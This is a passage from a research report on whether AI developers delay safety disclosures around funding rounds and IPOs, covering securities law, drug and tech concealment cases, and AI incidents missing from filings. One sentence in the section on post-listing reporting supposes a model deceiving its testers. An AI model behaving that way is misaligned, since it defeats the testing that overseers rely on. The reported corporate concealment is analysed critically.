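The evidence on delayed write-offs applies less easily to AI developers, although the motive for delay is similar. A venture capitalist's new investors are buying into a new fund, so a failed investment in an earlier fund matters to them only as a sign of skill. Investors in an AI developer are buying part of the company that has the problem. They stand to lose more if the problem stays hidden, so they have more reason to look for it and a stronger complaint if the company concealed it.

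Venture capital firms also raise money less often than Anthropic, usually with years between funds, so researchers can clearly separate the periods before and after each one. Anthropic had two funding rounds and an IPO between February and November 2026. At that pace, a two-year rise in bad news like the one among the startups would overlap with several later sales. Researchers who looked only for a burst of admissions in the weeks after each sale could easily miss it.

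There are also few AI developers to study. Suppose safety disclosures arrive at random, and finishing a sale raises their rate by 30 percent. To find a difference of two standard errors, a researcher would need n disclosures from before sales and 1.3n from equally long periods afterwards, where:

0.3n / √(2.3n) = 2

This gives n of about 102, so the researcher would need roughly 235 disclosures in total. If the rate doubled, 36 would be enough. Data from a handful of developers could therefore provide good statistical evidence of a very large delay, but probably not of one the size of the effect in venture capital. The discoveries would also be harder to date than startup failures, for which there are state fee records.

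The injury and recall studies are about companies taking less care, rather than hiding what they know. The closest equivalent at an AI developer would be shorter testing or a smaller safety budget when a financial target is near. Private developers don't face quarterly forecasts from stock analysts, though a listed one such as Anthropic can expect to. They can face other targets, such as the milestone attached to Amazon's investment in OpenAI. If the pattern from factories holds, developers would be most likely to cut corners when they are close to such a target but not yet certain to meet it.

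## What must a company tell investors, and when?

US securities law limits how much bad news a company can keep from investors while it sells shares. The limits are loosest in a private funding round and tightest in an IPO. They protect people who buy and sell shares, so users of a flawed product benefit only if the news reaches them too.

### Private rounds

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares to the public must register the sale with the SEC and give buyers a prospectus, a document describing the business and its risks. Private sales to wealthy or professional investors are usually exempt. The company sends the SEC a short notice of the sale, and the investors get whatever information they can negotiate. In a round worth tens of billions of dollars, they can ask for extensive information, such as unpublished test results and written assurances about known problems.

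Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against fraud, covers private sales as well as public ones. The SEC has used it against companies that never went public, such as the blood-testing startup Theranos. The rule forbids false statements of material fact and half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because they leave out something material. If a developer tells investors that outside testers couldn't break its safeguards, but doesn't mention that its own engineers broke them last week, it has told a half-truth. An investor who sues must also prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, and that the deception caused a loss.

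A fact is material if it is important to a reasonable investor's decision to buy, sell or hold a security. The Supreme Court set the test in *TSC v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over disclosures to shareholders before a takeover vote. Under that test, an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that disclosing it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test, covering any fact a shareholder might consider important, because companies afraid of lawsuits would then bury shareholders in trivia.

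Many safety problems concern harm that may never happen. The Supreme Court addressed how to judge uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied being in merger talks while they were going on, and shareholders who sold before the merger sued. The Court held that the materiality of a possible event depends on its probability and its magnitude, weighed together. It gave no formula, but multiplying the two gives a rough estimate. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion finds one flaw with a 2 percent chance of destroying the company and another that is certain to cost $500 million to repair. The expected loss from the first is $10 billion, so by this estimate it matters 20 times as much to investors, even if the engineers think of the disaster as remote.

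Whether a risk is material depends on a probability that nobody can measure well, and the company makes the first estimate. Materiality also depends on the company as a whole, so the same accident may be material at a startup but not at a very large company. A flaw that harms thousands of users but costs a very large developer little might not be material.

If a company says nothing about a material problem, investors may have no claim under the half-truth rule. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) concerned a company whose terminals stored heavy fuel oil. In 2016, an international body adopted a limit on sulfur that threatened demand for that oil, but Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell 41 percent. An investor sued under Rule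 10b-5(b), arguing that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the threat. The Court unanimously held that breaking a disclosure rule isn't enough for such a claim. The investor must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules, but few of them apply to a private company selling to chosen investors.

The ruling gives companies an incentive to say little about their safeguards, because the more detailed claims a developer publishes, the more statements a later discovery could make misleading. Large investors can counter this by asking direct questions, since a false or incomplete answer would break the rule.

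### Tender offers

A tender offer must normally stay open for at least 20 business days. On 16 April, the SEC (2026) cut the minimum to 10 business days for some fixed-price cash offers, including those in which a private company buys back its own shares. The company must notify shareholders of a new price by 9 a.m. on the fifth business day before the offer expires, and of any other material change in the terms by 9 a.m. on the second business day before it expires. An outside investor buying shares from a private company's employees doesn't qualify for the shorter period. For companies that qualify, the change halves the minimum time during which bad news could emerge before the sale is final.

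Section 14(e) of the Securities Exchange Act forbids false statements, half-truths and other deception in tender offers. Silence can also be fraud in a tender offer, because insiders who know something material that the other side doesn't must disclose it or abstain from trading. Courts apply the same duty to a company that trades in its own shares. The duty comes from the trust shareholders place in the people running their company.

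When a company buys shares from its employees, this duty mainly protects them if the company is withholding good news. Suppose the company has an unreleased model that will double its value. Employees who sell without knowing this lose half of their shares' value, so the company must tell them or postpone the purchase. The company could also satisfy the duty by launching the model before the offer closes, but the launch would look like an attempt to raise the share price.

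Hidden bad news benefits the sellers instead. If the company pays $6 billion for shares at a $500 billion valuation when a secret flaw has cut its value to $400 billion, the shares are worth only $4.8 billion. The sellers gain $1.2 billion at the expense of the shareholders who keep their stock. If an outside investor buys the shares, that investor bears the loss, and any employee who knows about the flaw must disclose it or keep their shares.

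### Publicity before an IPO

Section 5 of the Securities Act forbids a company from offering shares to the public before it has filed a registration statement. Lawyers call breaking this ban "gun jumping" (Securities Law Blog, *SEC Proposes Simplification Of Filer Status Categories*). The ban can cover publicity that increases demand for the shares, even if it doesn't mention the sale. After filing, the company may promote the offering, but it must use an approved form for most written sales material and can't complete any sales until the registration takes effect. A company that breaks these rules may have to delay its IPO or let buyers return their shares for a refund.

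Rule 135 lets a company announce that it plans an offering, provided it says very little. Anthropic used this rule for its June notice, which was seven sentences long and gave no price or number of shares. Rule 163B lets a company talk privately with large institutions, before or after filing, to find out whether they might buy. A developer can therefore show them an unreleased model before the public knows about it, though the law against misleading statements applies there too.

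Rule 169 allows a company that isn't yet listed to keep publishing factual business information of a kind it has regularly published before, as long as the information is meant for people such as customers and suppliers rather than investors. The rule doesn't cover forecasts or news about the offering.

Most product launches and system cards fit this description if the developer has published similar material for years. A research paper on a known flaw probably does too. A prediction about what the next model will be able to do does not, and a sudden series of interviews with the chief executive would worry the company's lawyers. After Playboy published an interview with Google's founders during the company's 2004 IPO process, Google added the interview to its registration statement. Publicity outside Rule 169 can still be legal if it doesn't promote the shares, and a plain report of a safety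 failure is unlikely to promote them.

The "quiet period" around an IPO is therefore a poor excuse for holding back bad safety news. A company may publish more slowly and carefully during this period, because lawyers will compare each publication with the registration statement. But the quiet period didn't stop Anthropic from releasing Claude Fable 5 in the same two weeks that it submitted its draft registration statement, or from publishing warnings about AI.

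Even these limits may loosen. Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, would welcome changes to rules that the agency hasn't updated in more than 20 years. Atkins argued that companies now communicate with employees, customers and investors very differently than they used to.

### Liability for the registration statement

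Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires the registration statement to include material risk factors. It discourages generic ones and requires a summary if the section exceeds 15 pages. When the SEC extended risk factors to annual reports in 2005, officials expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night", according to Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*. Many companies responded to the 15-page rule by keeping the long version and adding a summary.

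Fear of lawsuits helps explain the length. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue if a registration statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that it should have included. The company can be liable even if nobody there knew that a statement was false, but its directors and banks can defend themselves by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. Damages can't exceed the shares' offering price, but in a sale of $81 billion they could still be very large.

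Unlike Rule 10b-5(b), Section 11 also creates liability for leaving out required facts even when the omission makes no other statement misleading. The Supreme Court drew this contrast in the Macquarie case. A long list of possible disasters isn't a complete defense, because a company that warns that its safeguards "could" fail, when it knows they already have, may be telling a half-truth.

A company must make its S-1 public at least 15 days before the road show. This gives investors and journalists some time to look for such problems, but they may have no way of learning what the company left out.

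### A safeguard fails ten days before closing

Suppose the developer from the earlier example has shares on sale at a $500 billion valuation. Ten days before the sale closes, its engineers discover that a safeguard has failed. If investors knew, they would value the company at $400 billion. Information that would lower the valuation by one-fifth is almost certainly material.

In a private round, what a company must disclose depends on what it has already said and signed. If it told investors that the safeguard worked, it should correct that before they commit. The contract will usually contain assurances about the business that must still be true at closing, and if the failure makes one of them false, the investors can normally refuse to pay. If the company has said nothing relevant, *Macquarie* seems to protect it. But relying on that would be risky, because some courts have also applied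 the duty to disclose or abstain to companies selling their own shares.

If investors signed a binding contract before the discovery, Rule 10b-5 may give them little protection, because courts generally treat a sale as happening when the parties commit to it. Those investors would have to rely on the contract. Whether or not investors are already bound, the company can tell them about the discovery in confidence. Securities law doesn't require it to tell anyone else, including people who are using the model.

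In a tender offer, the company's duty depends on who is buying. Suppose the company itself is buying, the offer expires on a Friday, and the engineers find the failure on the Tuesday of the week before. The company has until 9 a.m. that Friday to announce a lower price without extending the offer. If it says nothing and pays the old price, the sellers have no complaint, but the directors may have to explain to the remaining shareholders why they overpaid. If an outside investor is buying, the company must correct anything misleading it has told the buyer, and executives who know about the failure can't sell without disclosing it. An employee who doesn't know about it can legally sell.

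An IPO usually closes within a few days of pricing, so the company would discover the safeguard failure during the road show. It would have to amend its registration statement before the statement took effect and get the correction to buyers before they committed, and it might need to postpone the sale. The correction would be public, so the company might want to repair the safeguard first, but it couldn't sell the shares in the meantime without telling buyers about the failure.

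The same discovery could legally stay secret for months after a private round but become public within days during an IPO.

### After the listing

A listed company must report certain events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. These events include mergers, bankruptcies and the departure of senior executives. They also include cyberattacks, for which the four days start when the company decides the attack was material. The list doesn't include failed safeguards or alarming test results. A developer might therefore have to report the theft of a model within days of judging it material, but could often wait until its next regular report to disclose that the model had been deceiving its testers.

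That report is normally the quarterly Form 10-Q, which must include any material changes to the risk factors. On 5 May, the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026). For a problem that doesn't trigger an 8-K, the change would roughly double the longest wait between scheduled reports. The plan was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton published criticism from a group of professors who think the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms (*How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*, 2026).

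Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") stops a listed company from giving material news to selected investors or analysts before the public gets it, unless they have agreed to keep it confidential. A private developer can brief its main shareholders on a safety problem and tell nobody else, but once it is listed, an informal briefing like that would usually require a public announcement too.

The SEC proposed several other changes in 2026 that would reduce what new public companies must do. Maynard Nexsen's *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting* describes one that would keep a company out of the strictest reporting category for at least five years after its IPO. Even a company worth $1.5 trillion would qualify for lighter disclosure. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Significant Reforms to Registered Offering Framework* describes a related proposal that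 would let some newly listed companies start marketing further share sales immediately, without breaking the rules against promoting a sale too early (known as gun-jumping). Today, only companies with at least $700 million of publicly traded shares can do this. Companies that can sell more stock at short notice can more easily time a sale to come just after good news.

Few of these ideas had become law by late 2026. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that many of the SEC's recent proposals are not final. One change did take effect in September 2025, when the SEC stopped blocking IPOs by companies that require shareholders to take their claims to private arbitration instead of court. According to Atkins, Delaware has prohibited such requirements for federal securities claims, but a company incorporated in another state might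 be able to impose one. Companies could then have less to fear from Section 11, since investors might have to bring their claims one at a time.

### Harms that never reach the filings

Even a company that obeys all these rules may say nothing about harm to people who don't own its shares. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved to see how often this happens. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. Two versions of Claude did the sorting, and the larger one agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 incidents.

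For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed reports both before and after the event. The researchers checked whether the company had warned of that type of risk beforehand, and whether it then either warned of the risk in its next report or reported the incident itself.

| Result | Disclosed before the incident | Disclosed afterwards | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
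| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

Two incidents involving Google in November 2024 illustrate the difference. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned of that type of harm in its filings both before and after the incident. Changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, but Alphabet never mentioned that type of risk in its filings.

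Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for 2 percent of harms to society, which include disinformation and the concentration of power. Companies that warn about more risks will match more incidents by chance, so the researchers estimated this effect by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. Chance alone would have produced advance warnings for about 29 percent of the harms to society, but companies gave advance warning of 1 percent.

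The filings' coverage of incidents has improved for most kinds of harm. The share of all incidents they missed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. For harms to society, the share missed hardly changed, from 99 percent before 2024 to 96 percent since.

The figure of one half depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the filings did not cover 42 percent of incidents. When a warning about any AI harm counted, they still did not cover 26 percent. But an incident counted as covered may have matched only a vague sentence. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, and when they had already warned of a risk, they rarely updated the warning to reflect the incident. Filings are therefore a poor source for measuring disclosure lags.

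Leaving an incident out of a filing isn't necessarily illegal. A single bad answer from a search engine won't change the value of Alphabet, so a reasonable investor might not care about it. Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them. The harms to society missing from the filings may have cost the companies nothing, or the companies may have failed to disclose real financial risks. The researchers think the first explanation is likelier, because filings cover discrimination and privacy harms much better, and the victims of those harms can complain or sue.

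Whether this is a fault in the law depends on what securities filings are for. Supporters of financial materiality think companies should disclose only what matters to investors. They expect serious harm to others to reach the filings eventually, because it leads to fines, lawsuits or lost customers. Supporters of double materiality want companies to also disclose the harm they do to other people, even if it never costs the company anything. European sustainability rules already use this approach, although none of their ten topics is specifically about AI.

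The SEC is moving further towards financial materiality. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) asked for ways to keep the rules from requiring immaterial disclosures. In the Texas speech, Atkins suggested protecting companies from liability for omitting the effects of well-publicized events likely to affect most companies. The concern is reasonable because investors can miss an important warning in 90 pages of unimportant ones. But an industry-wide harm can still be serious, and outsiders may need to know which company's product is causing it.

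Some evidence suggests that putting safety information into financial filings helps people other than investors. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records. They also propose fining companies for harm to the public, which would make the harm a financial risk that companies would have to disclose without any change to the definition of materiality. The European Union's AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide annual revenue for prohibited uses of AI.

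Fines would have to be large and likely for this to work. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine of 7 percent would be $3.5 billion. If the chance of that fine is one in ten, the expected cost is $350 million, which investors in a company worth $500 billion could reasonably ignore.

A private developer has no SEC filings in which to disclose anything, and neither fines nor double materiality would change that. The researchers had to exclude OpenAI for this reason, even though it was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

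## What happened when drug and technology companies sold shares while holding bad news?

Court and regulatory records sometimes show when a company learned of bad news, a date researchers usually lack. The seven companies below all sold shares or a business, or planned to, around the time they had bad news about a product or an incident. Many of the dates come from SEC complaints, which give only the SEC's side, and most of the companies settled without a trial.

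| Company and its bad news | Company knew | Sale | Buyers told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopure: regulator barred a trial as unsafe | 9 April 2003 | April to July 2003, and later | 24 December 2003 | 24 December 2003 |
| AVEO: regulator recommended another trial | 11 May 2012 | January 2013 | 30 April 2013 | 30 April 2013 |
| Clovis: drug worked less often than announced | 19 June to 7 July 2015 | 8 July 2015 | 16 November 2015 | 16 November 2015 |
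| Theranos: its own device could run few tests | By September 2013 | Late 2013 to 2015 | Late 2015 | Late 2015 |
| Yahoo: hackers stole user data | December 2014 | July 2016 (main business) | About 20 September 2016 | 22 September 2016 |
| Uber: hackers stole user data | November 2016 | Tender offer opened November 2017 | Shortly before the public | 21 November 2017 |
| Cruise: driverless car dragged a pedestrian | By 3 October 2023 | Employee sales suspended in November 2023 | Unclear | 24 October 2023 |

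### Three drug companies

Biopure's main product was Hemopure, a blood substitute made from cow's blood. In March 2003, the company asked the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for permission to test Hemopure on trauma patients. On 9 April, the FDA imposed a clinical hold, which barred Biopure from starting the trial, because patients in an earlier trial had suffered serious harm.

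Biopure sold shares a week later, twice more in early May and again on 23 July, according to the SEC's complaint against it. Those four sales raised about $25 million. The SEC (2005) put the total for April to December at more than $35 million.

Biopure disclosed the hold after the stock market closed on Christmas Eve, 259 days after the FDA imposed it. The shares fell 17 percent over the next two trading days. The July sale does not fully explain the silence, because Biopure waited another five months after it to disclose. The company had never made a profit and kept needing money, so it may never have had a convenient time to disclose. In the same press release, Biopure also said that SEC staff were preparing to recommend a lawsuit against it, which probably explains the timing of the disclosure better than any share sale does.

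One of Biopure's offering documents had briefly revealed another piece of bad news. In July, the FDA had sent the company a "complete response letter", meaning it had finished reviewing Hemopure for use in surgery and had not approved it. The letter listed more than 220 problems and questions, but Biopure presented it as encouraging, and the company's shares rose 22 percent. On 12 September, a new prospectus used the term "complete response letter", and the shares fell 6.5 percent on the next trading day. Biopure told investors that a junior lawyer had made a mistake, and filed a corrected prospectus without the term.

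BioCentury's *Biopure hematology news* reports the company's defense that it didn't think it had to disclose a hold on a proposed trial for a new use. This defense is less convincing because, according to the SEC, the FDA had based the hold on safety data from the surgery application, on which Biopure's future depended. The company settled in 2006 without admitting or denying the allegations (SEC, 2006).

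AVEO Pharmaceuticals' kidney cancer drug, tivozanib, slowed the disease, but patients who took it in a large trial were dying sooner than those who took an older drug. On 11 May 2012, FDA staff recommended a second large trial, which AVEO expected to cost at least $83 million and take about three years. In January 2013, AVEO raised $53.8 million from a share sale without telling buyers about the recommendation.

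AVEO disclosed part of the problem. The SEC (2016) alleges that executives told investors about the FDA's concern over survival and said they were addressing it with "additional analyses". They prepared a script for questions about further trials, in which they would decline, if pressed, to speculate about what the FDA might want. AVEO's risk factors warned that it couldn't be certain how many trials the FDA would require. Its Japanese partner, Astellas, had attended the FDA meeting and suggested telling investors that there would be another study, but AVEO didn't.

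The FDA made the recommendation public on 30 April 2013, in a briefing paper for the outside experts who were about to vote on the drug. AVEO released its own briefing paper that day and left the recommendation out. Its shares fell 31 percent. AVEO later paid a $4 million penalty, again without admitting or denying the allegations, while the SEC pursued three former executives. A jury found one of them, the former chief financial officer, liable for misleading investors.

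On 31 May 2015, Clovis Oncology announced a response rate of 60 percent for its lung cancer drug, close to the 63 percent reported for a rival drug. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumors shrink by a set amount. Under the rules of Clovis's trial, a response counted only if a second scan confirmed it. The company didn't say that its figure included responses that no second scan had confirmed.

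According to the SEC (2018), Clovis's chief executive received nearly final data on 19 June showing an unconfirmed rate of 45 percent, and wrote to a colleague that it seemed "worrying". On 7 July, management received the final data for the drug's FDA application, which showed an unconfirmed rate of 42 percent and a confirmed rate of 31 percent. The next day, Clovis raised $298 million with a presentation that still cited 60 percent.

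In November, the FDA told Clovis that it had to use the confirmed rate. The company disclosed a rate of 28 percent on 16 November, and its shares fell from $99.43 to $30.24. At the lower price, Clovis would have had to sell more than three times as many shares to raise the same amount.

The SEC charged Clovis with negligence, not deliberate fraud. Executives hoped the rate would improve before they updated the FDA 90 days later. The company, its chief executive and its former chief financial officer agreed to pay more than $20 million in penalties, according to the SEC's *Biopharmaceutical Company, Executives Charged with Misleading Investors About Cancer Drug* (2018). Investors bought shares on an outdated figure, but the case does not show that anyone deliberately delayed the bad news for the sale.

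Clovis presented its good results at a large annual cancer conference 38 days before the sale, and the SEC describes that presentation as a necessary step in raising the money. Because Clovis could choose when to sell shares but not when the conference took place, it more likely timed the sale to follow the presentation than the other way around.

### Why drug trials make clean tests

Drug companies are unusually good subjects for studying delay because people outside the company record many of the important dates. The FDA keeps minutes of its meetings and sends its decisions by letter. AVEO had a copy of the minutes recording the FDA's recommendation for a second trial before its executives went home. Inside the company, statisticians produce dated sets of results, so investigators can later establish when the results arrived, even though outsiders may not be able to predict the timing.

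A trial's written plan also defines success in advance, which makes a poor result harder to explain away. Companies must register most trials publicly before the results are known. Biopure, AVEO and Clovis each depended heavily on one product, so there was little doubt that bad news about it mattered to investors. When the FDA consults outside experts, it publishes its briefing papers a few days before they meet, and the company can't postpone publication.

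Even with these records, people can disagree about when a company had bad news. Clovis had two response rates, and some of its managers hoped that the FDA would accept the higher one. The date is usually much less clear for an AI developer, whose engineers may see a model behave strangely in March, reproduce the behavior in April and agree in May that it is dangerous. Unless an outside body is involved, nobody else records any of those dates, and a researcher's choice of date could change the disclosure lag by up to two months.

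### Theranos and its launch

Theranos is the only one of the seven companies for which a product launch mattered as much as silence about bad news. This private company said it could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. In 2010, it told the pharmacy chain Walgreens that it would be ready to test customers' blood on its own device by the end of that year, but the launch was delayed until September 2013.

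The device still wasn't ready as that date approached. The SEC (2018) alleges that in July 2013 founder Elizabeth Holmes and president Ramesh Balwani asked engineers to modify other manufacturers' machines so that the launch could go ahead. Theranos had more than 200 tests on its menu, but its own technology never ran more than about 12 of them.

Theranos was also running out of money. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2025) wrote in *USA v. Holmes* that in November 2013 Balwani told Holmes the company had $15 million in cash, while it was spending up to $2 million a week. At that rate, the cash would have lasted less than two months. From late 2013 to 2015, Theranos raised more than $700 million.

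The launch helped Theranos raise cash. The company sent potential investors a binder that included press articles about the new service, and at the end of 2013 Walgreens agreed to pay part of a $100 million fee early. But these records don't show that the need for funds made Theranos launch earlier. The launch was nearly three years late, and its date came from an agreement with Walgreens. The shortage of cash would, however, have given Theranos a strong reason not to postpone the launch again.

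Investors tried to check the technology. Theranos invited some of them to give blood in a room with one of its devices, and let them believe the device was testing it. According to Nguyen, the device was running a "null protocol" while staff secretly tested some of the samples on other companies' machines. The drug company Pfizer had asked technical questions years earlier, found the answers evasive and had no meaningful dealings with Theranos after 2008. Holmes later put Pfizer's logo on a favorable report about the technology, and investors who saw it thought Pfizer had vouched for the device.

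News reports exposed the problems in late 2015, about two years after the launch, so investors and the public found out at the same time. Separate juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud, and the appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025 (Nguyen, 2025, in *United States of America v. Elizabeth A. Holmes*).

The verdict in Holmes's trial was mixed. The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding three investors from the 2014 round, but couldn't reach a verdict on the charges involving three who had bought shares in late 2013, soon after the launch. It acquitted Holmes of defrauding patients, although one patient had testified to receiving a false positive HIV result.

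### Two data breaches and a crash

Within days of a December 2014 intrusion, Yahoo's security team learned that Russian hackers had stolen what the team called the company's "crown jewels", including users' email addresses, phone numbers and birth dates (SEC, 2018). Yahoo agreed to sell its main business to Verizon in July 2016 for about $4.8 billion. During the negotiations, it told Verizon about past incidents but left out this one, according to Shearman's *SEC Issues $35 Million Fine For Alleged Failure To Disclose Data Breach*. Yahoo told Verizon about the breach in September 2016, about two days before it told the public.

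Yahoo's shares fell 3 percent, a loss of nearly $1.3 billion in market value, and Verizon later paid $350 million less for the business. Yahoo disclosed a second, larger breach before the two companies agreed on the lower price, so the reduction can't be attributed to the 2014 breach alone.

Yahoo had already kept quiet for about 19 months when it signed the deal with Verizon, so the sale can't explain its initial silence. At most, the sale gave it a reason to continue. The deal wasn't final when the news came out, so Verizon could still negotiate a lower price, but people who had bought Yahoo shares on the stock market during the silence couldn't renegotiate what they had paid.

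Fear of a regulator explains Uber's concealment of a data breach better than any plan to sell shares does. In November 2016, hackers told the company that they had taken data on 57 million riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 and had them sign confidentiality agreements. Ten days before the hackers made contact, Uber's security chief had testified to the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating a previous breach. In 2022, a jury convicted him of obstructing that investigation.

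Uber's new chief executive took over in August 2017 and had the breach investigated. The Japanese investor SoftBank was then negotiating to buy a large stake in the company, mostly from existing shareholders. Uber told SoftBank about the breach before telling the riders and drivers whose data the hackers had taken, and later said it had a duty to inform a potential investor. It announced the breach on 21 November.

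SoftBank opened its tender offer a week after Uber announced the breach, at a price that valued Uber at about $48 billion, roughly 30 percent below its previous valuation. The two sides had been discussing a discount of about that size for months, so the breach does not explain all of it. But SoftBank knew about the breach when it set the price, as did the employees and early investors who decided to sell.

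The link between safety news and share sales ran the other way at Cruise, a driverless car company controlled by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, another car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its statements to journalists and a written report to the federal road safety regulator.

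California's Department of Motor Vehicles made the dragging public on 24 October, when it suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise's lawyers later found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video, but that a poor internet connection interfered and nobody described the missing part aloud. In 2024, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

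Cruise regularly let its employees sell their shares, but it suspended these sales in mid-November 2023, about three weeks after the public learned the full story. There is no good evidence that Cruise had withheld the information to protect the sales. It had a more immediate reason to withhold it, because it needed its permits to keep its cars on the road.

### Did the sale cause the silence?

A share sale gave Biopure, AVEO and Clovis an obvious reason to withhold bad news, but it doesn't explain how long they withheld it. AVEO had known about the recommended trial for eight months before it sold shares, and its investors found out more than three months after the sale. Clovis waited 131 days after its sale to disclose its bad news. If these companies had been hiding bad news only to complete the sale, they would likely have released it sooner.

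Fear of lawsuits may help explain the wait. A company that announces bad news a week after selling shares risks being sued by the buyers, who will suspect that it knew beforehand. Waiting several months makes the connection less obvious and leaves time for the problem to go away. This makes delay at AI developers harder to test for, because they could have held back bad news even if there was no burst of admissions just after funding rounds.

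Outsiders had more influence than the companies' own calendars on when the news came out. The FDA forced it out at AVEO and Clovis, journalists exposed Theranos, and a state regulator revealed what had happened at Cruise. Biopure was facing an SEC lawsuit. If AI developers behave similarly, the date of a disclosure may depend more on who is investigating them than on when they are raising money.

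When investors examined a company before buying in, they sometimes forced it to reveal bad news, but usually only to them. Around September 2015, another drug company that was thinking of buying Clovis examined its data under a confidentiality agreement, saw the lower response rates and withdrew. Clovis's shareholders knew nothing about this and relied on the 60 percent figure for another two months. When SoftBank was in talks with Uber, by contrast, the public heard about the breach soon after SoftBank did. The new chief executive's investigation may have contributed more to that disclosure than the talks did.

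If a large investor in an AI developer withdrew after finding a serious problem, a confidentiality agreement might likewise stop the investor from saying why. The developer could then offer the same shares to a less careful buyer.

### Cases that regulators never bring

Regulators sued these companies because they had hidden something, or appeared to have done so. Such cases can show that companies sometimes sell shares while holding bad news, and how they do it. They can't show how often it happens. The number of cases depends on three things:

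cases = sales by companies with bad news × share that hide it × chance of being caught

Suppose 1,000 companies sell shares while they have bad news, and regulators bring cases against five for hiding it. Concealment could be rare or very common, depending on what share of the companies that hide bad news get caught. If regulators catch half of them, 10 companies hid it, but if they catch one in a hundred, 500 did.

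These records leave out companies that disclosed their problems before selling shares and companies that canceled a sale because of bad news. They may also leave out companies that hid bad news and were lucky. If Clovis's response rate had risen back to 60 percent, as its executives hoped, its shares might never have collapsed and the SEC would have had little reason to investigate.

Lawsuits are also more likely after a large fall in the share price or a long silence, so the cases in court records probably involve more damage and longer delays than is typical. These records contain very little evidence about short delays. A developer that found a problem ten days before a funding round closed, and announced it two weeks later, could say it had been investigating, and that would often be true. Much of the suspicion about AI developers concerns delays of about this length.

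A better way to estimate how often companies hide bad news is to start with every company that received it. Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA did this in a 2015 study in the medical journal *BMJ*. They compared 61 letters in which the FDA declined to approve a new drug between 2008 and 2013 with what the companies had announced. For 11 of the letters, the company issued no press release. The FDA asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, and companies never mentioned 13 of those requests in a press release. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one company mentioned this in its announcement.

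These figures suggest that silence like AVEO's about a recommended trial was common. They may overstate concealment somewhat, because a company could have disclosed the information in a securities filing instead of a press release. Lurie and colleagues didn't examine whether the companies were selling shares. Matching the letters to the dates of share sales would show whether companies about to raise money were more likely than others to keep quiet.

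## Do AI launches cluster around funding rounds, tender offers and investor milestones?

Launches are easier to study than hidden bad news because the dates of launches and most share sales are public, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether AI companies launch more models around share sales. Buhai's proposed tests of release timing don't involve share sales.

The closest studies use launch dates for other purposes. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) examines how financial markets react to new models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) includes a calendar of 36 flagship launches, but it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. *PHBench* (2026) tries to predict which startups will raise a Series A, usually their first large round of venture capital, from how their products did on Product Hunt, a website for showing off new products. Only 0.78 percent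 of launches there preceded a Series A within 18 months. *PHBench* doesn't test whether planned funding affects the timing of launches, which is the suspicion about AI developers.

### Eleven share sales

Anyone who looks for a launch near a share sale will probably find one unless the definition of a launch is fixed first. In the count below, a launch is major if the model became generally available and its developer presented it as its best general-purpose language model. This excludes image and video generators, smaller or cheaper versions, coding models and restricted previews. A sale is a "hit" if a major launch came within 14 days before or after it.

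The sale date is the day the company announced the sale or, for a listing, the first day of trading. The exceptions are xAI's 2025 sale, which the bank Morgan Stanley announced, and OpenAI's tender offer, whose date comes from press reports. Fortune's *AI startup valuations are doubling and tripling within months* (2025) also places that offer in October 2025.

| Share sale | Date | Last major launch before | First major launch after | Hit? |
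|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, $3.5 billion | 3 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7 days | Claude 4, 80 days | Yes |
| OpenAI, $40 billion | 31 March 2025 | GPT-4.5, 32 days | o3, 16 days | No |
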